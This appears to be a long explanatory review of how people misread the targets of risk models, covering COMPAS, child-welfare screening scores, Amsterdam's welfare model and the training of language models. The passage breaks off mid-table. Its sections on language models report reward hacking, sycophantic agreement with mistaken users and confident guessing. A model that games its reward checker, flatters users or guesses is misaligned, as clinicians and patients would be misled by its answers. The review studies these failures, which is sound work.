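Finally, the error rate of denials is different from the error rate of the forecasts, which would also have to include forecasts that didn't lead to a denial. The inspector general's data are even weaker evidence about the tool. When naviHealth's refusals of nursing facility admissions were appealed, 97% were overturned, but if UnitedHealth's account is right, its staff had stopped using nH Predict for these decisions a year earlier.

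### What the Lokken case can decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which concern the company's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court will therefore not rule on whether the forecasts were accurate, and a jury could find that the company broke its promise even if they were. It could also find that the company kept its promise because doctors made the decisions, even if they refused care that patients needed.

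To support their claim for damages, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a kind of review they did not get.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, which bears directly on the alleged 1% target, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. The company had argued that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, but the court left that question for later.

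The court refused to order the release of the tool's data, rules and source code because it did not see how they were relevant to a contract claim. That is reasonable for a contract claim, but the case may end without anyone outside the company learning which past stays were used to create the label, or whether the developer left out patients whose insurer had ended their care.

The dispute is still open. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again denied the allegations about error rates and staff targets and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Elkins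 (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, later extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other changes. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a further scheduling order from 18 September.

### COMPAS and the sentence

Judges have used scores from COMPAS, a commercial assessment from Northpointe (now Equivant). It combines an offender's criminal record with answers to questions about topics such as drug use, work and friends. Corrections departments use it to decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Its risk scales rank a person from 1 to 10 against a comparison group, so a 10 puts someone in the riskiest tenth of that group but doesn't mean they are certain to reoffend.

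The company's guide for practitioners defines reoffending as a new arrest that leads to a charge, so the score reflects policing as well as behaviour. It also forecasts what people do when they are free, but a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how a prison term would change that behaviour. Someone with a high risk of rearrest might be no less risky after three years in prison. Sentencing also has aims that no forecast covers, such as matching the punishment to the seriousness of the crime.

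The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned them when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't challenge it.

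The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep consulting the scores, with limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning with five points:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
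- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as riskier than they should.
- The comparison group is national, and nobody had checked the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer made COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

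This is an unusually direct attempt by a court to prevent a misreading, but the limits are hard to apply. When the alternative to prison is probation, a judge who relies on the score to doubt that someone is safe in the community is already close to choosing prison. The court accepted the sentence because the trial judge had given other reasons and said it would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim nobody can check.

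ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes another Wisconsin case, in which Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said that this was probably what he would have given without the scores. By that estimate, misreading the scores had added six months to the original sentence.

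ProPublica checked the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both were right, and several researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both standards when two groups have different rearrest rates. Both sides also treated rearrest as an accurate record of who had reoffended, so neither calculation would reveal whether police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct.

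### The Allegheny tool and a prediction about the agency

When someone phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The law requires an investigation for the most serious allegations. For the rest, the county has since 2016 given screeners a score from 1 to 20, calculated from its existing records, such as earlier reports about the family and time in jail. An investigation is the default for scores at the top of the range, although a supervisor can overrule it. Under county policy, investigators don't see the score, so that it won't influence what they find.

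The score estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The original version also predicted whether someone would call about the child again, but the developers dropped that target in 2018. They chose removal because deaths and near-deaths are too rare to train on and much abuse goes unrecorded. The county does record every removal, and a removal usually means that several professionals and a judge thought the danger was serious.

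Removal is still an action by the agency. A child whom caseworkers removed unnecessarily counts as a 1 in the training data, and a child who suffered in a home they judged safe counts as a 0. The label also exists only for reports that the county investigated, a problem known as selective labels. Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the inputs are skewed too, because the county's databases record a family's use of public services but not its use of a private therapist or nanny. Frequent contact with the state can make poor families look more dangerous than they are, just as poor access to health care made sick people look healthier than they were.

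The best evidence for the tool comes from hospital records, which are kept outside the agency. In 2020, the tool's developers and their colleagues reported that children with high scores had far more hospital visits for injuries, including injuries from abuse and self-harm, than children with low scores. Like the blood tests in the study of medical spending, these records measure the intended outcome without relying on the label. They make it hard to argue that the score tracks only the agency's habits. But they can't show how much of each family's score comes from danger and how much from poverty or surveillance, or whether an investigation would have prevented the injuries.

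The tool's effect on racial disparities is still disputed. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared call workers' decisions with those that would have resulted from following the score mechanically. The gap in investigation rates between Black and White children was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 under the score alone. The county never meant the score to decide by itself, so the outcome depends on the workers, who had differing ideas of what the score measured.

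### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office wanted a model to help it decide which benefit applications to investigate for errors or fraud. The city tried harder than most governments to make the model fair, and published an unusual amount about how it went. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

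The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose the same readable type of model that had exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, so that staff could see what raised a score. The city also hired outside reviewers and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

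The target here is closer to the decision than in the other three cases, because a welfare office choosing whom to investigate does want to know whether an investigation would find something. But an investigation can turn up an honest mistake, so a flag does not necessarily mean fraud. The labels also came only from people the office's staff had already chosen to investigate.

In early tests, Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases, and the disparity largely disappeared. In the city's 2023 pilot on live applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the existing process did and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city ended the project that November.

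Nobody has established why the correction failed. The training cases may have differed too much from ordinary applicants, or the short pilot may have been too small to give stable estimates of bias. Smart Check was supposed to help the city investigate fewer people, more accurately and more fairly, but on the pilot's live cases it achieved none of these aims. The city found this out because it had decided beforehand to compare the model with its own staff and to stop if the model did no better.

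### Are such systems legitimate at all?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that these failures are inherent in the whole approach. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Developers usually justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper describes seven flaws that undermine those claims and checks for them in eight prominent systems, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the algorithm that predicted medical spending.

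Several of the flaws are already familiar: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the label may differ from the outcome people care about, and the model may score people who differ from those it was trained on. The paper adds that social outcomes are hard to predict at all, that adjusting an algorithm can't remove disparities whose causes lie outside it, and that people can change their behaviour to get a better score. The last flaw is that if an agency gives people a real chance to contest a decision, it has to pay staff to reconsider cases and loses much of the efficiency that made the system attractive.

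The flaws recur across such different fields that an agency should have to show its own system is free of them before using it, and a high AUROC doesn't show that. This argument can't establish that every such system does more harm than the alternative, since it involves no comparison between the two. A judge working without a score also predicts the future, from fewer cases and with nobody checking the results.

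*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines bail decisions made in New York City from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the information on file, and asked whether using its ranking of defendants would have led to better decisions than the judges made.

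The researchers could not observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court, a problem known as selective labels. They got around it by comparing lenient and strict judges who received broadly similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The model picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well, which leaves 80 people free. If fewer of those 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge. This comparison uses only the recorded outcomes of defendants who were released.

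The researchers estimate that following the model instead of the judges could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

If the judges had goals that the label omits, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities, the comparison would make them look worse than they were. The researchers call this omitted-payoff bias and tested for it. Under the model's decisions, arrests for new crimes, including violent ones, would also have fallen. When the researchers required the model to jail no larger a proportion of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had, nearly all of the gain remained. They could not test for goals that the data don't record,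 such as keeping a parent at home, and their check on violence relies on arrests.

The study shows that, for one narrow decision with a quick and fairly well-recorded outcome, a model's ranking could beat the judges' on several goals at once. It simulates what would happen if courts followed the model. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines what judges in Kentucky did after a law required them to consult a simpler risk score. Releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

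The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues ask for evidence that a system improves decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues show what some of that evidence would look like. Smart Check failed a comparable test. Child protection has at least one randomised trial, in which Grimon and Mills gave some screening teams in a Colorado county access to a tool similar to Allegheny's. Children whose cases those teams handled had about 30% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not achieve this by investigating the highest-scoring cases more often, so something other than following the forecast helped the children.

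## What do users think a model predicts, and what corrects them?

To find out what people believe a model predicts, researchers have to ask them or listen to them at work. People's decisions aren't enough to go on, because someone who completely misunderstands a score may still happen to agree with it.

### What doctors ask about a model

Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides an explanation of each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the assistant was good and bad at, whose medical standards it reflected, and what it was "designed to be optimized for". They compared this to what they learn about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

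How a doctor should read an assistant's output depends on which errors its developers tuned it to avoid. Suppose they tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A doctor who knows this can take "no cancer" as fairly strong evidence and "cancer" as a reason to look again. A doctor who assumes the assistant treats both errors as equally bad will trust its alarms too much.

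Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, report that when the team tried to write an introduction that answered such questions, the developers didn't have all the answers. For example, they couldn't say how well the model performed on crushed tissue, because the labels recorded only the grade of cancer. Through the question about the objective, the team found mismatches between what the model was trained to do and what pathologists needed, including how to balance different kinds of error. The team added labels and retrained the model on cases that pathologists find hard.

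An interviewer had asked those pathologists what they wanted to know, and doctors in ordinary practice may be less curious about how a model works. *Understanding clinical prediction models as 'innovations'* (Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 138 family doctors in north-west England, most of them recently qualified. Of these, 91% thought that training in understanding and communicating the models' output would help, but only 2% ranked transparency about a score's methods first among the things that would encourage them to use it. In focus groups with 18 doctors, most did not know the evidence behind the models. Only 14% of the doctors who received the survey answered it, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

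Patients misread scores too. One doctor in the survey described two men's reactions to QRISK, which estimates the chance of a heart attack or similar event within ten years. A man in his seventies with healthy habits scored 50% and felt there was little point in keeping them up. A heavy-drinking, obese man got a low score and took it as permission to carry on. Both men read the score as a judgment of their habits, but neither score showed how much changing those habits would affect the man's risk.

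### The call workers who saw the mismatch

The most detailed study of what users know about a model's target is *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), based on about 37.5 hours of observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The county's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but the workers saw their job as judging whether the child was safe now. One said the two-year forecast had "very little to do with immediate safety".

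Another worker recognized decision dependency even though the agency had provided almost no training on the tool. The worker noticed that the agency's own involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children".

The workers also had information about families that the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of the father's records, but the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, and each report could push the score up. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), from the university research lab GroupLens, quotes a worker who gave no weight to a prison term that had ended ten years earlier. An earlier statistical study, which Kawakami and colleagues cite, found that Allegheny's workers could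 reliably spot and override erroneous scores.

Some workers objected to using removals as the target, so proof that the tool predicted removals accurately would not have resolved their doubts. The county's managers interpreted those doubts differently. In 2018, a deputy director said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that it took time to get them to trust that the score was "telling them something real".

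Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners are using the tool effectively, since their decisions now match the predicted risk of removal more closely than before. The closer match suggests that the tool influenced the screeners, but it would indicate better decisions only if removal were a good enough proxy for danger, which the workers doubted.

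The developers wanted the long horizon to make workers consider lasting danger as well as the day's emergency. Some workers liked that idea but said they were unsure how to combine a two-year forecast with a judgement about immediate danger. So part of the mismatch was deliberate, but the county had not explained the choice well enough for workers to use it.

The workers also did not understand everything about the tool. The county had told them little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They taught themselves by betting on scores before looking them up, and by rerunning the tool with a relative left out to see what changed.

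Many of the beliefs workers formed this way were right, such as that a long history of reports raises the score. But they also thought that naming more people in a report always raised it. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators does, but the model gives the number of children a negative weight. One call screener told the researchers that the allegations didn't affect the score, then saw it rise after adding new allegations.

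Similar mismatches may be common elsewhere. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, list "mismatched objectives" among eleven problems that arise when care workers use machine learning. They drew the list from their own fieldwork, 22 published studies of tools in use, and workshops with 15 practitioners. Their example of this problem also comes from child welfare, so it is weak evidence about other fields. They suggest that the mismatch arises because managers often fix the target early, around goals such as long-term savings, before anyone considers what front-line staff have to decide.

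### A score of 8 out of 20

One supervisor in Allegheny worried that screeners would take "risk" to mean immediate danger. The name "risk score" leaves out the predicted outcome and the time period, so users have to fill these in themselves.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) documents users doing this. The study analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports about children. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20. As in Allegheny, the score ranked children by their predicted chance of removal within two years. The screen also showed the predicted percentage of children the authorities would remove at each score.

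All the caseworkers had received three hours of training. Someone in the room could usually explain the scores, but some workers said they didn't understand them or hadn't read the training materials. One explained that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors", which describes the model's inputs but not its output.

The teams discussed the scores from 1 to 20 and ignored the percentages beside them. In one meeting, a team that couldn't decide about a complicated report looked up the score and found an 8. Someone said that was probably close to how they were feeling. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me" and didn't know what it meant.

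The score shows only where a child stands in a ranking, but it is easy to misread as the probability of removal. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, though an 8 out of 20 looks like 40%. A score of 20, which looks close to certain, meant a 35% chance. Epic's sepsis scale is easy to misread in the same way.

The caseworkers may have lost little by ignoring scores in the middle, because the chance of removal changes only modestly there. The misreadings also seem to have had little effect on decisions. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's mind, and no overall association between scores and decisions. (The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers would be listening.)

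The recordings also show that caseworkers criticised scores selectively. When a score contradicted their decision, they pointed out that it relied on old records and missed the details of the current report. The criticism was fair, since the model did not use the current report at all. But the researchers never heard anyone question a score that agreed with the team. "If your decision is supported", one worker said, "you're good". Teams took a low score for a family with no history as support, even though it left out the current report just as a high score for a family with a long history did.

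### Explanations that look like causes

Users often ask what produced a score. Many tools show them *feature importance*, a measure of how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. People can easily read it as a list of things to fix.

Reinmund and colleagues saw this happen at an English organisation that was using machine learning to prevent falls among older people. Over six months, the lead researcher spent more than 100 hours observing the project and held 53 interviews. People on the project tried to use the model's most important inputs to work out which services to recommend, but then found that services could not change those inputs.

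The list misleads even when it contains something a service could change. Suppose owning a walking frame is the strongest predictor of a fall, because unsteady people get frames. Taking away someone's frame would lower their predicted risk but make them more likely to fall. The model learned which people fall, and showing what prevents falls would require different evidence.

Allegheny's workers wanted more explanations of this kind. One asked for the top three influences on each score, and another wanted to remove items and see how the score changed. This could be very useful for catching errors, such as counting the records of a father who never sees the child. But if removing that father from the form lowers a score from 18 to 11, the change only shows how the formula uses his records, not that keeping him away would make the child safer.

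### Following a score without believing it

Some users understand a score's limits and follow it anyway. In Allegheny, a supervisor who wants to dismiss a report with a score of 18 or more has to write a justification. Workers knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they dismissed such reports, and believed there was an unspoken limit. One described helping a screener with a case that had a high score but raised no safety concerns, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

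This pressure can affect people who don't think it does. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while the researchers watched, the same screener switched from dismissing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing the score, and said "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level at which county policy required an investigation.

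Workers could send comments about scores that looked wrong, but some who got a reply said it only explained why the score was right. Several had stopped commenting, so the county lost information about the tool's weaknesses from the people best placed to notice them.

Doctors can feel a similar pressure from the law. A respondent in Brown and colleagues' survey said that once a score is in a patient's record, a doctor has to be "very confident and brave to ignore it". Many doctors also value scores as protection from blame, and justifying treatment decisions ranked second among the advantages that respondents saw in them.

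Better staff training wouldn't solve this problem, because staff already know what the score can't show. If managers count how often staff disagree with the score, and ask for reasons only when they do, staff will act as though the score measured danger, whatever they believe.

### Does it help to tell people the target?

The obvious remedy for a misreading is to tell users what the model predicts. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which everyone who saw a score had been told what it predicted. The 2,140 participants were members of the public recruited online. About half acted as judges deciding whether to jail defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans.

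In each setting, half the participants saw a model's prediction as a percentage. This was the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, or that a loan applicant would default. Before seeing any predictions, these participants read about what the model predicted, its training data and its accuracy. All participants also read about the other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or the aim of helping people on low incomes, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start.

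Green and Chen wanted to know whether the score changed only people's estimates of risk, or also how much risk they would accept. Asking one person for both an estimate and a decision would have drawn attention to risk, so a quarter of the participants estimated risks and the rest made decisions about the same cases.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
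| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of rejection for an applicant with an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

People who saw the score thought applicants were much safer, and their estimates were more accurate. Yet they rejected about as many applications as before. Green and Chen calculate that if the score had changed only the estimates, the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15%. They conclude that seeing a risk score made people less willing to accept risk.

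The loan results may also reflect a tendency to reject roughly the worst fifth of applicants, whatever the percentages. In that case, the score changed the numbers attached to each applicant without changing anyone's tolerance for risk. Either way, accurate information about default didn't lead to the decisions it seemed to support.

In the bail setting, the score made people respond more sharply to differences in risk. They became 6.3 percentage points less likely to jail a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to jail one with an estimated risk of 60%. They jailed slightly fewer people overall, but the change in how they weighed risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and White defendants by 1.9 points, compared with what better estimates alone would have produced.

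The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

So people can correctly state what a model predicts and still focus so much on that outcome that they neglect others that matter. This differs from misreading the target, and a clearer label on the screen won't fix it. The experiment can't show that explaining the target is useless, because every participant who saw the score also saw the explanation. The participants were also not judges or loan officers, and their choices affected no real defendants or applicants.

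Practice may work better than explanation. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised online experiment in which novices screened reports of child maltreatment with help from an AI model. The training let them work through many cases quickly, with nothing at stake. The novices came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. How they explained their decisions showed that they had learned to use the written story of each case, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on its prediction.

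*Training Towards Critical Use* judges people by how they weigh a prediction against what they know, because a label that doesn't match the worker's goal can't serve as the right answer. The drawback is that resembling experienced workers doesn't prove good judgement. In Douglas County, for example, experienced caseworkers criticised the score only when it conflicted with their own judgement.

In a survey after the study, one specific instruction stood out as the most useful part of the pathologists' training material. The team had found that general pathologists sometimes mistook the mildest grade of prostate cancer for the next one up, and that the model was better at telling the two apart. So the introduction advised them to consider the model's opinion carefully if they were unsure between those grades and it chose the milder one. Earlier drafts had given standard performance statistics,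 which pathologists didn't know how to turn into a strategy.

The 20 pathologists in that study worked faster and agreed with specialists more often when they had the assistant's help. But all of them had read the introduction, so the study can't separate the introduction's effect from the assistant's. *Hello AI* also didn't compare doctors who knew the model's objective with doctors who did not. Both studies show that pathologists want to know what a model is for, but neither measures how much knowing it improves a diagnosis.

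## Are large language models misread in the same way?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reply to text with text. Patients ask them about symptoms, doctors ask them about diagnoses, and analysts ask them to write code for new risk models. The replies often sound like the judgement of someone who has weighed the evidence. Developers have no large set of such judgements to train on, so they use other labels, which change from one stage of training to the next.

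### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a huge collection of text. At each point, it gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words called tokens). The label is the word the writer actually wrote next. If the model gave that word a probability of *p*, the error is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total error, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

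Suppose 100 passages in the collection describe a headache in the same words. Seventy go on to name a tension headache, 29 a migraine and one a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The total error is smallest when the model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. These probabilities are well calibrated for what people write, but they may not match how often patients have each condition, since people don't write about every headache they get.

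Even if 1% were the true risk of a bleed, a doctor couldn't decide what to do from that number alone. Suppose missing a bleed is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Sending 100 such patients home then causes 1,000 units of harm on average, and scanning them all causes 99. The doctor should therefore scan for a bleed, even though it is the least likely diagnosis and the most likely continuation of the text is "tension headache".

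*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In its example, a 41-year-old woman tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of a bleed, and the tool doesn't ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up.

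They also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, models gave the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers kept only 20% of the information, the models should have deferred a diagnosis far more often, but the rate of deferral rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

The simulated consultations are better evidence of the problem than the training objective is, because the objective doesn't prove that a model must behave like this. Medical textbooks are full of warnings about sudden headaches, so a model that predicts text well can also predict what a careful emergency doctor would ask. Later training and the wording of the prompt affect which kind of text it produces.

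### Pleasing a rater

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on ratings of its replies. Commonly, people compare two replies and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce replies people would choose. Developers often train a second model to imitate the raters, and it supplies most of the ratings.

The label in this stage is a rater's preference. Raters usually prefer a correct reply when they can identify it, but otherwise they may choose the one that is clearer, friendlier or closer to what they already believed. A model that scores well with raters has learned what persuades them, much as a model trained on radiologists' readings learns what radiologists notice.

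Sivanathan and colleagues cite research finding that tuning a model to be warmer could increase its errors and make it more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded upset. If a patient writes "it's probably just stress", the model may agree where a doctor would have asked another question.

Models also tend to accept false premises. In one set of experiments that Sivanathan and colleagues review, researchers added an invented detail, such as a fake laboratory value or disease, to a clinical question. Models built on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. On another test of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question contained a plausible falsehood. Models were most easily misled when the falsehood appeared in authoritative clinical prose.

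A doctor who copied the wrong potassium level into a question could therefore get a fluent reply that seems to confirm it. These experiments don't show that the ratings cause this, because a model trained only to predict text would also tend to build on whatever it was given. The research on warmth is stronger evidence about ratings, since it changed how the model was tuned. Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies.

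### Passing tests, and why guessing pays

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, programs that must pass tests, and multiple-choice exams. These checks often measure correctness more directly than a rater's preference does, but the scoring can still teach a model to sound more certain than it should.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing. A correct answer typically gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

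*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

When a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

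A score that counts only correct answers also doesn't show how far a user can trust a model. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One guesses on 24 of the other 40 and gets them all wrong, so 71% of the answers it gives are correct. The other guesses on only two and gets both wrong, so 97% of its answers are correct. Both models would score 60, but a doctor would have much better reason to trust an answer from the second.

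High exam scores can mislead deployers in another way, because an exam question supplies all the facts. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the full description. When people used the same models to assess the scenarios, they identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and did no better than people without the models. These models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed, but a newer model's exam score wouldn't show whether it has.

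### When a safety score becomes the reward

Most clinical conversations have no answer key, so some developers write an automated scoring system and train the model to do well on it. This lets them set a penalty for each kind of mistake. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practises interviewing simulated patients. It loses 3 points for a clinical contraindication (something that could harm that particular patient), 2 for inventing a fact, 2 for missing a sign of danger and 1.5 for underestimating how urgent the case is.

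This is an exception to the claim by Sivanathan and colleagues that no stage of training makes a model represent how much worse some errors are than others. But the developer chooses the penalties, just as it would choose the cut-off on a risk score. Here, the penalty for missing a sign of danger is no larger than the penalty for inventing a fact. The system also sorts the errors into two groups and counts only the worst one in each, to avoid penalising related failures twice. A conversation that loses 3 points for a contraindication therefore loses no further points for an invented fact, which is in the same group.

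Models can also find ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports two examples from training models on diagnosis. Models added rare diseases to the list of possible diagnoses in every case because this sometimes earned points. The automated checker rewarded vague diagnoses, since a broad description matches many diseases. A doctor who saw a rare disease on such a list would reasonably think the model had included it because of something about the patient.

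The researchers responded by adding a penalty for vague diagnoses. The checker compares each diagnosis with a list of similar but wrong ones from the original case, and counts it as too broad if it fits most of them.

Not every safety score fails in this way. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) trained a small language model using a score built from a database of drugs, diseases and bodily processes. The score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1. The first falls when a reply would push the body outside safe limits, the second measures whether the medical links in the reply are plausible, and the third falls as the worst drug interaction gets more severe. A single dangerous interaction can therefore pull the whole score towards zero.

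In each round of training, the model wrote eight replies to each question and learned to favour a high-scoring reply over a low-scoring one. The table compares the resulting model with a version of the same model trained on 5,000 human preferences.

| Measure | Trained on human preferences | Trained on the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe by the score used in training | 69.5% | 90.8% |
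| Replies that passed a separate rule-based check | 65.2% | 86.4% |
| Detection of dangerous drug combinations (F1, a measure of accuracy) | 72.8% | 91.6% |
| Replies in which doctors found a physiologically impossible statement | 14.1% | 5.1% |

The first row alone would prove little, since the model had trained on that score. Abdullah and colleagues warn that a model could raise it by replacing a drug's name with a broad class of drugs, by adding caveats while still recommending the same treatment, or by telling people to ask a doctor. They did not find that their model had done this, and the other rows suggest real improvement. A model that had only become vaguer would probably not have got so much better at detecting specific drug combinations.

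The doctors didn't know which model had written each reply, but they reviewed only 100 replies per model, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, rather than the reported 5.1%. The scenarios were also invented, and the score may work less well on real medical notes, which are longer and messier.

### What doctors make of a cited answer

Many clinical assistants now search a library of guidelines and textbooks and cite what they find. Doctors can open the cited sources, which should make errors easier to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries.

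Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and its sources. Before answering again, they judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

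The sources made a large difference when the doctor and the assistant disagreed.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the assistant | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant was right, and the doctor switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
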